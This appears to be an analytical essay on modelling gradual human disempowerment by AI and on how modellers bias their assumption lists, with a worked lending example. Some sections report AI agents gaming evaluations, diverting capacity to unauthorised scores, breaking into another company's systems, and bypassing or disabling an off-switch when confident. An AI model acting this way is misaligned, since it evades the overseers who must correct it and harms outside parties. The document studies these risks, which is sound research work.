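An owner who notices a divergence may still delegate. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay. The paper proves that an owner should hand over every possible decision only if the agent is almost perfectly aligned. But handing over one kind of decision can make sense despite significant misalignment, if the agent knows more or can do things the owner can't.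 A city might therefore be willing to delegate building applications but not its budget.

The fourth row includes Oberman's adviser, because a person who keeps approving its answers has no reason to look for a problem.

### Why misaligned agents can slow delegation

Many readers expect worse agents to bring about disempowerment sooner. Whether they do depends on who pays. Let $g$ be what the city saves by delegating an application and $L$ the harm from the system's divergent aims. If a share $s$ of the harm falls on the city, and the city notices a share $v$ of that, it delegates when

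$$g > s\,v\,L$$

Suppose delegation saves a city \$40 and causes \$100 of harm. If the city bears and notices all the harm, it doesn't delegate. If residents bear \$70 of the harm, the city bears only \$30, so it delegates. It also delegates if it bears all the harm but notices only \$30 of it. An auditor who found the other \$70 would then end the delegation. When residents bear the harm, the city may already know about it and have no financial reason to stop.

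Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI ($\alpha$) and how much to spend on security ($d$). Its profit is

$$\pi = (\theta+\mu)\alpha - \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+d}\,\lambda\alpha\theta - d$$

where $\theta$ is the AI system's capability, $\mu$ the firm's readiness to use it and $\lambda$ the severity of a security breach. The third term is the chance of a breach multiplied by the damage. When $\lambda\theta$ is at least 1, choosing the best $d$ and then the best $\alpha$ gives

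$$\alpha^* = \theta + \mu + 1 - 2\sqrt{\lambda\theta}$$

as long as this is positive. It falls as capability rises whenever $\theta < \lambda$, so better AI can lead a firm to deploy less. With $\mu = 5$ and $\lambda = 4$, the result changes direction if the firm pays only part of the damage:

| Share of the damage the firm pays | Deployment at $\theta = 1$ | Deployment at $\theta = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
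| All | 3 | 2 |
| A quarter | 5 | 6 |
| None | 6 | 9 |

The losses in Choi's model come from breaches rather than from the agent's aims, and the result requires that firms give more capable systems broader access. The same reasoning, however, applies to any loss that grows with a system's capability and access. A modeller who assumes "misaligned agents" without specifying who bears the losses leaves open whether better AI speeds up or slows delegation.

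Pinter's model adds a loss that all firms share. Each firm's agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that earns it a score, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The agent values both the score and the firm's profit, so losing profit discourages it from diverting capacity. In Pinter's numerical example, agents can settle on diverting none if the weight they give the score is at most 0.020. An agent with a misaligned aim therefore doesn't always act on it.

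With a weight of 0.023, the same economy can settle at about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity diverted. Diversion raises the chance of a common loss that destroys 99% of output, from about 14% at the lowest of these levels to 99% at the highest. High diversion sustains itself because a likely loss makes profit worth less to the agent but doesn't change the value of the score. If the loss reduced the score in the same proportion, this feedback would disappear.

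Owners in the model ignore their own contribution to the shared risk, so they can install too much AI capacity. But in a two-sector example, they install too little in one sector. A modeller therefore can't assume that owners delegate too much, even when outsiders bear the loss. Pinter also measures output and welfare, not people's influence.

### Whether a faithful agent defers

An agent that aims only at what its owner wants may still bypass the owner. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent considering an action worth $U$ to its owner. The agent can act at once, switch itself off (worth zero), or propose the action and wait for the owner to either allow it or switch the agent off.

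Suppose a housing scheme is worth either +10 or −10 to the city, and the agent thinks it is good with probability $p$. Approving it at once is worth $10(2p-1)$ on average. If the agent waits for a planner who judges wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$, the average is $10(p-\varepsilon)$. For an agent that leans towards approval, waiting is better when

$$\varepsilon < 1-p$$

The agent therefore defers if the planner is less likely to be wrong than the agent is. An agent that is 60% sure defers to a planner who errs up to 40% of the time, but one that is 95% sure defers only if the planner errs no more than 5% of the time. An agent that is certain gains nothing by waiting even for a perfect planner, and it bypasses any planner who sometimes errs.

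Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version for a person who always chooses rationally. An agent that is unsure whether the action is good or bad strictly prefers to wait for such a person, while an agent that is certain will wait only if the person is rational in this sense. They also consider people who make mistakes, but less often as the stakes rise. Deferring isn't always desirable. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Designers also can't simply make agents as unsure as possible, because an agent with too little confidence is ineffective.

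The agent's confidence and the planners' error rate can both change over twenty years. An agent that is 90% sure defers to planners who err 5% of the time. If experience makes it 97% sure, and the planners get out of practice and err 10% of the time, it bypasses them even though its aim hasn't changed. A modeller who fixes the agent's uncertainty at its starting level may therefore be assuming twenty years of deference.

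The original off-switch game covers one decision, and the person is the only source of information about what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, gather information and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, because the original assumptions about both are typically unrealistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) changes the structure so that the person sends messages about their preferences. A specification therefore has to state the agent's uncertainty and the person's error rate separately from the agent's aim.

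### Aims that the market selects

A bad aim can spread among AI systems without anyone choosing it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies three conditions from evolutionary biology to AI: systems differ, later systems inherit traits from earlier ones, and some traits lead to more copies. All three could hold if developers copy whatever sells.

The outcome then depends on whether alignment gives systems a competitive advantage. According to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), alignment survives competition only if it does. If aligned systems start with half the market and lose 2% relative to their rivals every quarter, they have about 17% after twenty years and eventually almost none. If buyers' preference for aligned systems turns that loss into a 1% relative gain each quarter, they have about 69% after twenty years.

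Researchers have reached different conclusions about which case is more likely. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that misalignment emerges when language models compete for audiences, and that developers have guardrails against catastrophic uses but nothing comparable against optimising a model for sales or engagement. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) simulates farming communities of AI agents in which looking after human welfare leaves less for expansion, so selection works against it. Agents that enforce norms pragmatically seem better at preserving alignment than merely altruistic agents.

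*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) finds that competition can help users. Suppose a doctor consults three drug companies' AI models, and each overrates its own drug by 2 points and underrates the other two by 1 point each. The errors cancel, so the doctor can do as well as with one unbiased model. But if all three exaggerate the benefits of drugs over exercise, that error remains. Whether suppliers' biases differ or coincide is therefore a Type U (uncertain) decision for most formal models.

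### Whether people stay in charge

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require hostile agents. Organisations deploy many AI systems, so an agent that obeys its owner often serves a firm or a ministry. If these organisations need people's work and taxes less, their plans will take less account of people, and obedient agents will carry out those plans efficiently. A manager who spends a day on a decision that a rival's system makes in a second may also lose the contract, even if both firms' systems are perfectly obedient. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that the first such rivals will be teams of people and AI assistants, whose work could drift away from human values and still outcompete people working alone.

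Critics reply that fully faithful agents would leave people in charge. An owner could ask an agent whether a plan would take away the owner's power, and shareholders and officials have selfish reasons to ask. An agent could also compete as hard as any rival and still let its owner decide what to do with the proceeds. On this view, the real danger is that a few people gain power over everyone else.

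Part of this dispute is about which outcome to measure. Suppose the agents that run a city of 1,000 adults faithfully serve only ten of them. Human wishes still determine every decision, so people as a whole have lost no influence, but the 100 residents with the least influence have none. Giving every resident an equally capable agent might restore their influence, but people would still make almost none of the decisions themselves. The critics' reply is strongest when the measure is the influence of people as a whole. Without further assumptions, it doesn't work for the influence of the least influential residents or the share of decisions people make themselves.

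The rest of the dispute is about cooperation. If only half the cities follow their agents' advice to keep their planners, the pressure to cut costs remains. Nobody knows whether cooperation becomes easier or harder when everyone has better advice.

### Goals that contain the conclusion

A modeller can check an assumption about an agent's goals by making everything else favourable, so that there is no competition, oversight requires no resources and the regulator responds at once. If the city still loses control at every strength of the agent's aim, the aim alone produces the result. This would happen under the assumption that "the agent earns reward for every decision that people can't reverse". The opposite assumption, that "an aligned agent never reduces people's influence", also fixes the result in advance because it rules out disempowerment by definition.

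The usual remedy is to replace the aim with something a developer could train a system to pursue, such as sales, approval or test scores. The rest of the model then determines whether people lose influence. Selection models should be checked for the same problem. If alignment can only be a disadvantage, it always dies out, and varying the size of the disadvantage changes only the speed, as with Sahoo's equation for capacity.

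Published results often mix assumptions with findings. Pinter assumes that diversion raises the risk of a common loss, and derives that the same economy can settle at low or high diversion. The paper therefore can't be cited as showing that misaligned agents endanger the economy, because it assumes that they do.

### Agents that exceed their authorised scope

Pinter cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who documented agents exploiting evaluations in a controlled coding environment, and a real incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Such cases justify including agents that pursue a score outside their authorised task, and allowing for part of the loss to fall on outsiders. A modeller who assumes that agents never exceed their scope now has to give a reason, such as strict access controls.

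The known cases don't establish how often such divergence happens in ordinary work. A city that decides 12,000 applications a year would see about one violation a year if the rate were one in 10,000, and 120 if it were one in 100. A modeller can't estimate that rate from tests designed to provoke failures. The cases also don't show a lasting aim of gaining power, since pursuing a score is enough to explain why an agent exploits an evaluation. Nor do they show how much divergence goes unnoticed, because they include only what somebody noticed.

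The break-in also suggests that $s$ can change. Hugging Face suffered the direct damage, but OpenAI paused some of its own training afterwards. Publicity or fear of regulation may have shifted part of the loss back to the owner.

Pinter also asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates imply little diversion. He calls the exercise exploratory. It measures the models' opinions rather than how agents behave.

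Counting violations also misses harm that an agent does within its permissions. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary. If the planning system has unnecessary permission to change the city's zoning records, it can do a lot of damage without exceeding its authorised scope.

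## How a model builder can tilt the list, and what guards against it

Several different assumptions are defensible about each of competition, oversight, institutions and agents' aims. A modeller can therefore steer the verdict by choosing which of them to list. A referee who checks the entries one at a time will find nothing wrong, because the bias comes from which assumptions were selected.

A modeller can tilt the list without intending to. Someone who expects cities to lose control will more easily think of ways that could happen, and will probably stop looking for alternatives once the results look right. Someone who expects cities to cope can make the same mistake in the other direction.

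### Four ways to tilt

The simplest way to tilt the list is to leave out an alternative. A list of institutional responses that contains "no change", "weakening" and "late response" looks varied, and each of the three has some support. But without "tightening", no regulator in the model ever becomes stricter in time to help. Leaving out a whole decision point is even harder to notice. If no specification includes a budget for retraining planners, readers can't spot the gap by checking the options, because retraining isn't on the list.

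A modeller can also add near-duplicate assumptions to one side of the list. Planners might forget how to assess applications, lose touch with recent rulings, or never learn the work because an AI system does the easy cases that juniors used to practise on. All three assumptions are defensible. If the only opposing entry is "planners keep their skills", three quarters of the specifications contain a loss of skill. If the modeller merges the three into one option, the share falls to half.

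Duplicates affect only claims about how often cities lose control, not claims that they can or must lose it. Omitting an option can make it seem that cities must lose control, since that option may have been the only counterexample.

A modeller can also tilt the list by demanding more evidence for unwelcome assumptions than for welcome ones. For example, a modeller might reject the assumption that councils rebuild their planning staff, on the grounds that no study has followed a council for twenty years after it delegated. The same modeller might accept the assumption that councils fail to rebuild after writing only a paragraph about tight budgets, though no study has followed a council that failed to rebuild either. Each decision looks reasonable on its own, so the uneven standard is visible only when someone compares the two.

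A modeller can choose the outcome threshold after seeing the results. Suppose most simulated cities need between three and four years to take their decisions back. If the limit for a successful return is two years, nearly all of them count as having lost control, and if it is five years, hardly any do. Two years could be the length of a budget cycle and five the length of a council's term, so the modeller could justify either limit. Publishing the recovery times themselves, and not just the share of cities that exceed the limit, removes most of the advantage of choosing it late.

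### Do researchers' views shape their specifications?

The largest test so far comes from an experiment on immigration research. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) analysed the work of 158 researchers in 71 teams. Before starting, the researchers said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. All the teams then used the same surveys to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes, estimating 1,253 models in total.

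The estimates measure how support changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. An estimate of 0.01 means support rises by one percentage point.

| | Pro-immigration teams | Moderate teams | Anti-immigration teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 31 | 31 | 9 |
| Average estimate | 0.014 | −0.008 | −0.019 |
| Average score from referees | −0.33 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

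The average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by only 0.033, but 11.9% of the anti-immigration teams' estimates were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams'. When Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' size, skills, experience and academic disciplines, the gap between the averages grew to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031.

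They traced much of this gap to five choices:

- whether to combine attitudes to several programmes into one measure
- whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country or by yearly arrivals
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

Teams used 58 combinations of these five choices. Borjas and Breznau gave each combination the average estimate of all the models that used it, and compared the teams again. The gap was now 0.058, so the choices accounted for 68% of the original gap of 0.085. With a different measure of ideology, they accounted for 54%. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest average estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest.

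A competent researcher could make any of the five choices either way, so this looks like tilting through choices that are each defensible. But the experiment didn't record which models the teams tried and dropped, so Borjas and Breznau can't say whether anyone steered the results on purpose. They also offer a harmless explanation, which is that analysis takes time and researchers may stop when they find a result that makes a good story.

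### The dispute over four teams

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers but rejected the conclusion. They argue that the conclusion depends on a coding error in the variables for academic discipline, which effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradict it. When they corrected the error, the ideology effect was no longer significant. The effect also disappeared when they measured the outcome and weighted the models as an earlier paper on the experiment had done.

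Adjusting for discipline means comparing teams within the same disciplinary category. A team alone in its category has nothing to be compared with, so it has no effect on the estimate for ideology. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains that the four teams dropped out in this way, and that the link between ideology and results appears only after the adjustment. Borjas and Breznau agree that the adjustment makes the effect large. They defend it by arguing that a discipline can shape both a researcher's politics and their methods.

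In their reply, Breznau and Borjas call the claim of a coding error "simply false" and see no reason to correct their conclusions. They had already acknowledged that the sample was small. Part of this disagreement is about the word "error", since a deliberate coding scheme can produce a category with only one team. The finding is fragile either way, because it covers 71 teams but depends on how four of them are grouped.

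Both sides also ran a large set of specifications on the same teams. Borjas and Breznau found a significant effect in 88.2% of 883 models, using a lenient threshold of P < 0.10. Auspurg and Brüderl found no significant effect in 81 of 84. Neither count settles much, because the 883 models combine the specifications in Borjas and Breznau's paper, while the 81 are by design the ones that avoid the choices Auspurg and Brüderl object to. A reader who saw only one of the two lists would think the question was closed. The correction to the coding is more informative than either count because it changes one thing at a time.

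### What survives

Nobody in the dispute denies that the experiment shows how much freedom the teams had. A tenth of the estimates were at or below −0.071 and a tenth were at or above 0.052, so, depending on the team, one extra percentage point of immigrants could lower support for social programmes by seven points or raise it by five.

The role of ideology is unproven. The experiment's first report, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, found that expertise, prior beliefs and expectations barely predicted the results. Borjas and Breznau object that the earlier regression also controlled for the features of each team's model, and that ideology affects the results through those features. They are right in principle, since controlling for the features hides any effect that works through them. But their own estimate still has the problem of the four teams. The loss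 of significance also doesn't show that the effect is zero, because nine anti-immigration teams are too few to measure it well.

Sorting the teams also involved choices. According to Borjas and Breznau's *Supplementary Materials* (2026), a team counted as pro-immigration if more than half its members held strong views in favour, while a single member with strong views against was usually enough to make a team anti-immigration. A commenter on the blog post raised a more basic problem. Some libertarians like immigration because it might reduce support for welfare programmes, so not everyone who favours open borders would welcome a finding that immigration raises that support.

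Randomised experiments give better evidence of uneven standards. Borjas and Breznau describe a study by Abramowitz and colleagues in which each psychologist reviewed one of two manuscripts that differed only in their conclusions. Left-leaning reviewers rated the version in which student activists had better well-being higher than the other version. In a Norwegian study by Finseraas and colleagues, researchers rated the same research design more highly when its conclusion had left-liberal implications.

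In *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) gave a programming task to applicants for research jobs at an international economic organisation. Chance determined whether a simple coding mistake would produce a result the applicants expected or one they didn't. They were almost 20% more likely to detect the mistake when the result was unexpected. At that rate, a programmer who catches five in ten errors that produce expected results would catch about six in ten that produce unexpected ones. The remaining errors would therefore slightly favour the results the programmer expected.

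### From regressions to formal models

Ferman and Finamor's result applies fairly directly to modellers of disempowerment, because they write code too. The immigration experiment applies less well, because its teams worked with real surveys, which limited what they could find, and most of their estimates stayed near zero. A formal model isn't constrained by surveys, and its builder can often predict an assumption's effect without running the model. Both differences suggest that a model builder has more room to tilt the list than those teams had to tilt their estimates.

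Other differences point the opposite way. A small model's assumptions fit on one page and are open for anyone to challenge, while a team's choice of countries may be hard to find in its code. A modeller's preferences are also harder to identify than a view on immigration law. Someone who fears disempowerment doesn't want it to happen, but may still want a model to prove the fear justified. In the immigration data, what researchers expected to find was almost unrelated to their politics and had no significant effect on their results. The regression evidence is therefore a reason to check for tilting, but it can't be used to estimate how much to expect.

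### Climate economics

Economists have already argued about models that give their builders this much freedom. In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), Robert Pindyck criticized the models that economists use to put a price on carbon emissions, which combine a description of the climate with a description of the economy. He argued that a modeller can obtain almost any result by choosing the inputs, because some of them are arbitrary but have huge effects. He also argued that the formulas for damage from warming have no real basis in theory or data, and that the models give no information about catastrophic outcomes, which matter most.

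The discount rate, which converts future losses into today's money, illustrates the first complaint. Damage of \$1,000 a century from now counts as about \$370 today at a rate of 1% a year, and about \$20 at 4%. Economists have published arguments for both low and high rates, so a modeller can multiply the value of distant damage by nearly twenty and cite respectable work in support. This charge is stronger than Pfleiderer's complaint about chameleon models, because here the modellers intend their numbers to guide policy.

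Defenders of the models replied that governments have to put some value on emissions and will use a worse method if they have no model. John Weyant argued that the models have contributed useful insights to climate policy. Others proposed assigning probability distributions to the uncertain inputs and running the model many times. Pindyck answered in 2017 that this gains nothing, because modellers who don't know the right value don't know the right distribution either.

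That answer applies equally when someone reads a specification space as a probability, but it is weaker against a space that shows which assumption produces which result. If the estimated cost of carbon is high in every specification with a low discount rate and low in every specification with a high one, readers learn that the argument is about discounting, though not which rate to use. Pindyck's complaint about the damage formulas remains, since listing three formulas without evidence is no better than listing one.

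### The AI 2027 timelines model

A more recent dispute is about a forecast of AI progress. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called AI 2027 with a model that estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. In June, a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique. The model's authors answered in December, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

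The model extends a trend in "time horizons", measured by the research organisation METR. A system's time horizon is the length of the longest tasks it can complete at a set success rate, counted in the time that people need for them. The authors gave 45% weight to the assumption that growth is faster than exponential, with each doubling 10% easier than the one before. If the first doubling takes $t_1$ months and every later one takes $d$ times as long as the last, infinitely many doublings take

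$$t_1 + t_1 d + t_1 d^2 + \dots = \frac{t_1}{1-d}$$

months. With $t_1 = 5$ and $d = 0.9$, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. With ordinary exponential growth, a system that starts at 15 minutes reaches 256 hours by then. Yet the first two doublings take 9.5 months on one curve and 10 on the other, so early data can hardly tell them apart.

The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula. Titotal objected that the model would therefore predict nearly the same date if today's systems could handle only tasks of a few nanoseconds. The modelers reply that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of each doubling depends on how capable systems already are. This reply is fair, but it also shows that the two inputs are linked, so a robustness test that varies only one would mislead.

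Titotal's main complaint was that the forecast relied so heavily on a curve with so little support. The forecasters concede that their thinking was underdeveloped, but now believe they should have given the curve more weight. They argue that an AI system better than people at every coding task would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth can never reach in a finite time. They add that skills such as planning and correcting mistakes help with all long tasks, so progress on long tasks should come in larger jumps. The first argument implies only that growth must speed up eventually. The forecast depends on when that happens, and the forecasters rely on a best guess for the timing. Changing $d$ from 0.9 to 0.92, the value they later preferred, delays the infinite horizon in the example from 50 months to 62.5.

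The critique also led to the discovery of a bug. The model assumes that AI systems gradually speed up AI research. At the halfway point, the program used a speed-up of about 3.1 instead of the intended 1.9 or so. Fixing this moved the median date by nine months. Together, the fixes prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the authors' own moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 under one author's parameters. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

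The bug had made the forecast more dramatic, and nobody corrected it until outsiders looked. This fits the pattern in Ferman and Finamor's experiment, although one case can't show why the authors missed the bug. The authors paid each of the two critics \$500 and published how the correction weakened their headline result, which suggests they weren't trying to protect their conclusion.

Critics have to justify their choices too. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a commentator describes setting the probability of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero in the published code because it looked suspicious. Choosing zero on that basis is no better supported than choosing 45%. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal in places demanded too close a fit with past data. A model builder could report results for the two growth assumptions separately,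 so that readers could see the date each one gives without accepting anybody's weights.

### Fixing the list before running it

Before running anything, a modeller can write down the options, the exclusions and the outcome threshold, and file a dated copy. This prevents the modeller from moving the threshold later or quietly dropping an option that gives inconvenient results. It doesn't help if an option was missing from the start, or if the modeller already knows the results from an earlier version.

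The plan also has to be detailed enough to limit the modeller's later choices. In the immigration experiment the teams registered their models in advance, but according to the supplement, many of the plans were too incomplete to cover what the teams later ran. For a formal model the best plan is probably the input file, with every option written as an equation or a number. The modeller should still fix bugs and add good ideas later, but should label the additions and show the verdict with and without them.

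### Asking critics to nominate alternatives

People who expect a different answer are more likely to notice what is missing from the list. Heterodox Academy, a group that campaigns for a wider range of views in universities, treats Borjas and Breznau's study as evidence that research teams should include people who disagree with each other. The study is disputed, so it is weak support, but the AI 2027 case shows what a motivated outsider can find.

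Titotal's critique came out two months after the forecast, and the forecasters' full reply took another six. A modeller who asks critics before publication can change the list before anyone has quoted the result.

Critics may share the modeller's blind spots. Two people who disagree about regulators may both assume uninterrupted technological progress, so neither will nominate the alternative. Critics can also tilt the list by proposing five versions of the same reassuring mechanism. It would help to limit nominations to two per decision point and to apply the same evidence test to nominated options as to the modeller's own. But the modeller still chooses whom to ask, and could favour critics known for weak objections.

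### Rating assumptions without seeing the results

The peer-review experiments suggest that people judge a method partly by its conclusion, so it makes sense to hide the conclusion from reviewers. In the immigration experiment, four or five other researchers scored each model from a description, without knowing who had proposed it or its results. On average, they scored the moderate teams' models highest. Borjas and Breznau point out that the referees may have preferred conventional models, and that an unconventional one may be closer to the truth. Blind rating therefore does little to protect an unfamiliar assumption that is correct.

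Hiding a formal model's output from raters may not be enough, because a rater who sees an equation in which people's capacity can only fall knows how the model will end. The modeller can ask raters about the world before showing them the model, for instance how many planners a council typically rehires in the five years after a round of cuts, and then build the options from their answers.

Even an honest blind rating may not change the model. One AI 2027 author estimated how hard successive doublings would be without knowing what his answers implied for the growth curve. His estimates implied that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons. The team tried other functions, found no comparably simple one that fitted better, and kept the original form. They disclosed all this, so readers can judge the decision. A modeller who commissions blind ratings should say beforehand what score would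 remove an option.

### Publishing exclusions with reasons

A list of rejected assumptions lets readers look for omissions, which they can't do from the list of accepted ones. It is also the best protection against uneven standards, provided that the modeller applies each reason for exclusion to the accepted assumptions as well. Suppose the modeller rejects the assumption that councils rebuild their staff because no study covers twenty years. The same reason excludes the assumption that councils never rebuild, so the modeller must admit both or neither.

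Model builders may still come up with their published reasons after making their choices, and they can't report exclusions they never considered. Publishing the code and data as well partly compensates for this. Auspurg and Brüderl found the four missing teams because the materials were public, even though the article didn't list those teams as excluded.

### Finding the omission that reverses the verdict

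The last safeguard requires no judgement about motives, because it only tests whether removing or adding a single option changes the verdict. With three options at each of four decision points, there are 81 specifications, and removing one option leaves 54. The modeller already has those results, so checking all twelve options takes no new runs. If removing an option changes the verdict, that option needs the strongest evidence in the report. The modeller should then add each option left off the original list, one at a time, which takes 27 new specifications each, and publish any option that would reverse the verdict.

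Near-duplicates can defeat this check. If three entries describe the same loss of skill, removing one leaves two that can still produce the result, so the conclusion looks more robust than it is. The modeler has to add or remove related options as a group.

Dropping one option at a time can also miss choices that matter only in combination. In the immigration experiment, no single modelling decision explained much of the variation in results, but combinations of decisions did. Twelve options form 66 pairs, which a computer can check in moments if the model is small. This check can't cover options nobody listed, and finding those still depends on asking someone who expects the model to be wrong.

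## A worked example: listing and sorting the assumptions of a small delegation model

Imagine an industry of lenders that use AI systems to decide loan applications. The industry is invented, and so is every number in the example. Let $d$ be the share of applications that lenders decide without effective human review. It is 0.2 today and changes over time, in years, according to

$$\dot d = k\,d(1-d)\,[c - m - r(d)]$$

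The bracketed term is what a lender gains by skipping review of one application, as a share of the fee it earns. Skipping review saves the cost $c$. The lender loses $m$ if its AI system pursues something other than what the lender wants. The institutional penalty $r(d)$ covers the fines and legal costs a lender can expect for an unreviewed decision. The intensity of competition, $k$, sets how quickly lenders copy the more profitable practice. The factor $d(1-d)$ slows the copying when almost nobody or almost everybody skips review, and keeps $d$ between 0 and 1.

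With $k=1$, $c=0.15$, $m=0$ and a penalty of 0.10, the bracketed term is 0.05. The share then grows at 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.008 a year, or 0.8 percentage points a year.

The target claim is that $d$ ends above 0.9, with no time limit. The modeller starts with these options:

| Decision point | Options |
|---|---|
| Intensity of competition, $k$ | 0.5, 1, 2 |
| Oversight cost saved, $c$ | 0.05, 0.15, 0.20 |
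| Owner's loss from divergent agents, $m$ | 0, 0.12 |
| Institutional penalty, $r(d)$ | 0.10 (fixed), $0.5d$ (tightening), $0.125(1-d)$ (weakening) |

All three penalties equal 0.10 at today's $d$ of 0.2, so they differ only as $d$ changes from that value. The options give 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 specifications.

### Running all 54

The model can be solved by hand. The share rises while the bracket is positive, falls while the bracket is negative, and stops changing when the bracket reaches zero. The claim is therefore true exactly when the penalty stays below $c-m$ at every value of $d$ from 0.2 to 0.9.

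With the tightening penalty, $c=0.15$ and $m=0$, for example, the bracket reaches zero when $0.5d = 0.15$, so $d$ stops at 0.30. The end values for all combinations of $c$, $m$ and $r$ are:

| $c$ | $m$ | Fixed | Tightening | Weakening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0 | **1** | 0.30 | **1** |
| 0.20 | 0 | **1** | 0.40 | **1** |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
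| 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |

The claim holds in the four cells in bold. Each cell stands for three specifications, one for each value of $k$, so 12 of the 54 (22%) support the claim.

### Sorting the options

The intensity of competition, $k$, multiplies the whole bracket, so it changes only the speed, not the bracket's sign or the point where it reaches zero. This makes $k$ redundant for a claim without a time limit. Saraceno and Calcagnì note that a specification set can leave out combinations that are redundant or irrelevant to the target. Without $k$, the share is 4 of 18, which is still 22%.

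This is true here because only one quantity changes, but it isn't true of speed parameters in general. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, skill and delegation change together, so the speed of one can determine where both end up.

Suppose next that lenders' accounts show that skipping review saves between 15% and 20% of the fee. That rules out $c=0.05$, a Type N (nonequivalent) option, and the claim now holds in 4 of the 12 remaining cases. The share rises to 33% because the excluded option had produced only failures. The exclusion is legitimate because it is based on the accounts and would have applied equally if that option had always supported the claim.

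The two remaining values of $c$ are Type E (equivalent) for this claim. The accounts give no reason to prefer either, and there is a positive reason to expect the same verdict from both. With $m=0$, both exceed today's penalty of 0.10, but the penalty rises above both long before $d$ reaches 0.9. With $m=0.12$, both leave a net saving below 0.10, so skipping review isn't worthwhile even now.

Short and colleagues advise checking whole combinations as well as single options, since two defensible options may not fit together. Here, regulators might tighten the rules even if the AI systems cost lenders nothing ($m=0$), because borrowers bear the harm, for example when a system wrongly refuses people who are unlikely to complain. That combination is therefore defensible, and all 12 can stay.

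The owner's loss and the form of the penalty are both Type U (uncertain). Nothing in the example shows whether lenders or borrowers bear the cost of divergent agents, or how regulators will respond. The modeller therefore reports these cases separately:

| | Fixed penalty | Weakening penalty | Tightening penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m=0$ | Holds in 2 of 2 | Holds in 2 of 2 | Holds in 0 of 2 |
| $m=0.12$ | Holds in 0 of 2 | Holds in 0 of 2 | Holds in 0 of 2 |

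The claim holds in only four of the twelve cases, the ones where divergent agents cost lenders nothing and institutions don't tighten.

With more decision points, nobody could find such a condition by looking at a table. To find one, *IPMAN* proposes repeatedly splitting the results on whichever choice separates them best, then pruning the splits that explain little. In the example, the first split is on $m$. If each result is coded as 1 when the claim holds and 0 when it doesn't, this split accounts for half of the variation among the 12 results. Within the cases where $m=0$, the second split separates tightening from the other two penalties and accounts for the rest. Neither split is between the two values of $c$.

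The method doesn't replace the sorting. Applied to the original 54 specifications, it would drop $k$ automatically, but it would show $c=0.05$ as an important branch, because the results contain no information from the accounts. *IPMAN* warns that the tree doesn't show whether an option is defensible.

### Why the condition is better than a percentage

A reader who hears that the claim holds in 33% of specifications will probably think it has a one-in-three chance of being true. Hall, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Tasks and Visualizations in Multiverse Analysis Reports*, call this mistake an illusion of probability. The specifications are not randomly sampled, and Hall, Liu and colleagues add that they are not independent of each other and that authors and readers may disagree about which are valid.

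The example shows where the 33% comes from. One of the two values of $m$ allows the claim to hold, and so do two of the three penalties:

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The share is the figure someone would get by giving every listed option equal weight and treating the choices as independent. Nobody in the example has evidence for those weights, which result from how many options the modeller wrote down.

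Once the condition is stated, readers can assign their own probabilities to its parts. Suppose the two parts are independent. Someone who thinks it 80% likely that divergent agents cost lenders nothing, and 30% likely that institutions won't tighten, would get a 24% chance that both hold. Someone who puts these at 50% and 90% would get 45%. The two readers can then see where they disagree, and a measurement of lenders' losses would change both their estimates.

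Averaging the end values would be even worse. In the example, eight of the 12 specifications end with the share of unreviewed decisions at 0 or 1, but the mean of the 12 end values is 0.41 and the median is 0.23. A reader who saw only the median would think the share will hardly move from today's 0.2. *E-Values For Multiplicity Control In Multiverse Analysis* (2026) recommends reporting treatment effects separately for each specification, and averaging them only in the rare cases where the specifications are effectively exchangeable.

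Hall and colleagues propose treating every result that occurs as possible. This avoids the illusion, but it shows only that $d$ may or may not end above 0.9, not what the answer depends on. Hall and colleagues see the same problem with any summary of the outcomes, because it doesn't show which choices led to each one. The condition includes that information.

### Tilting the same list

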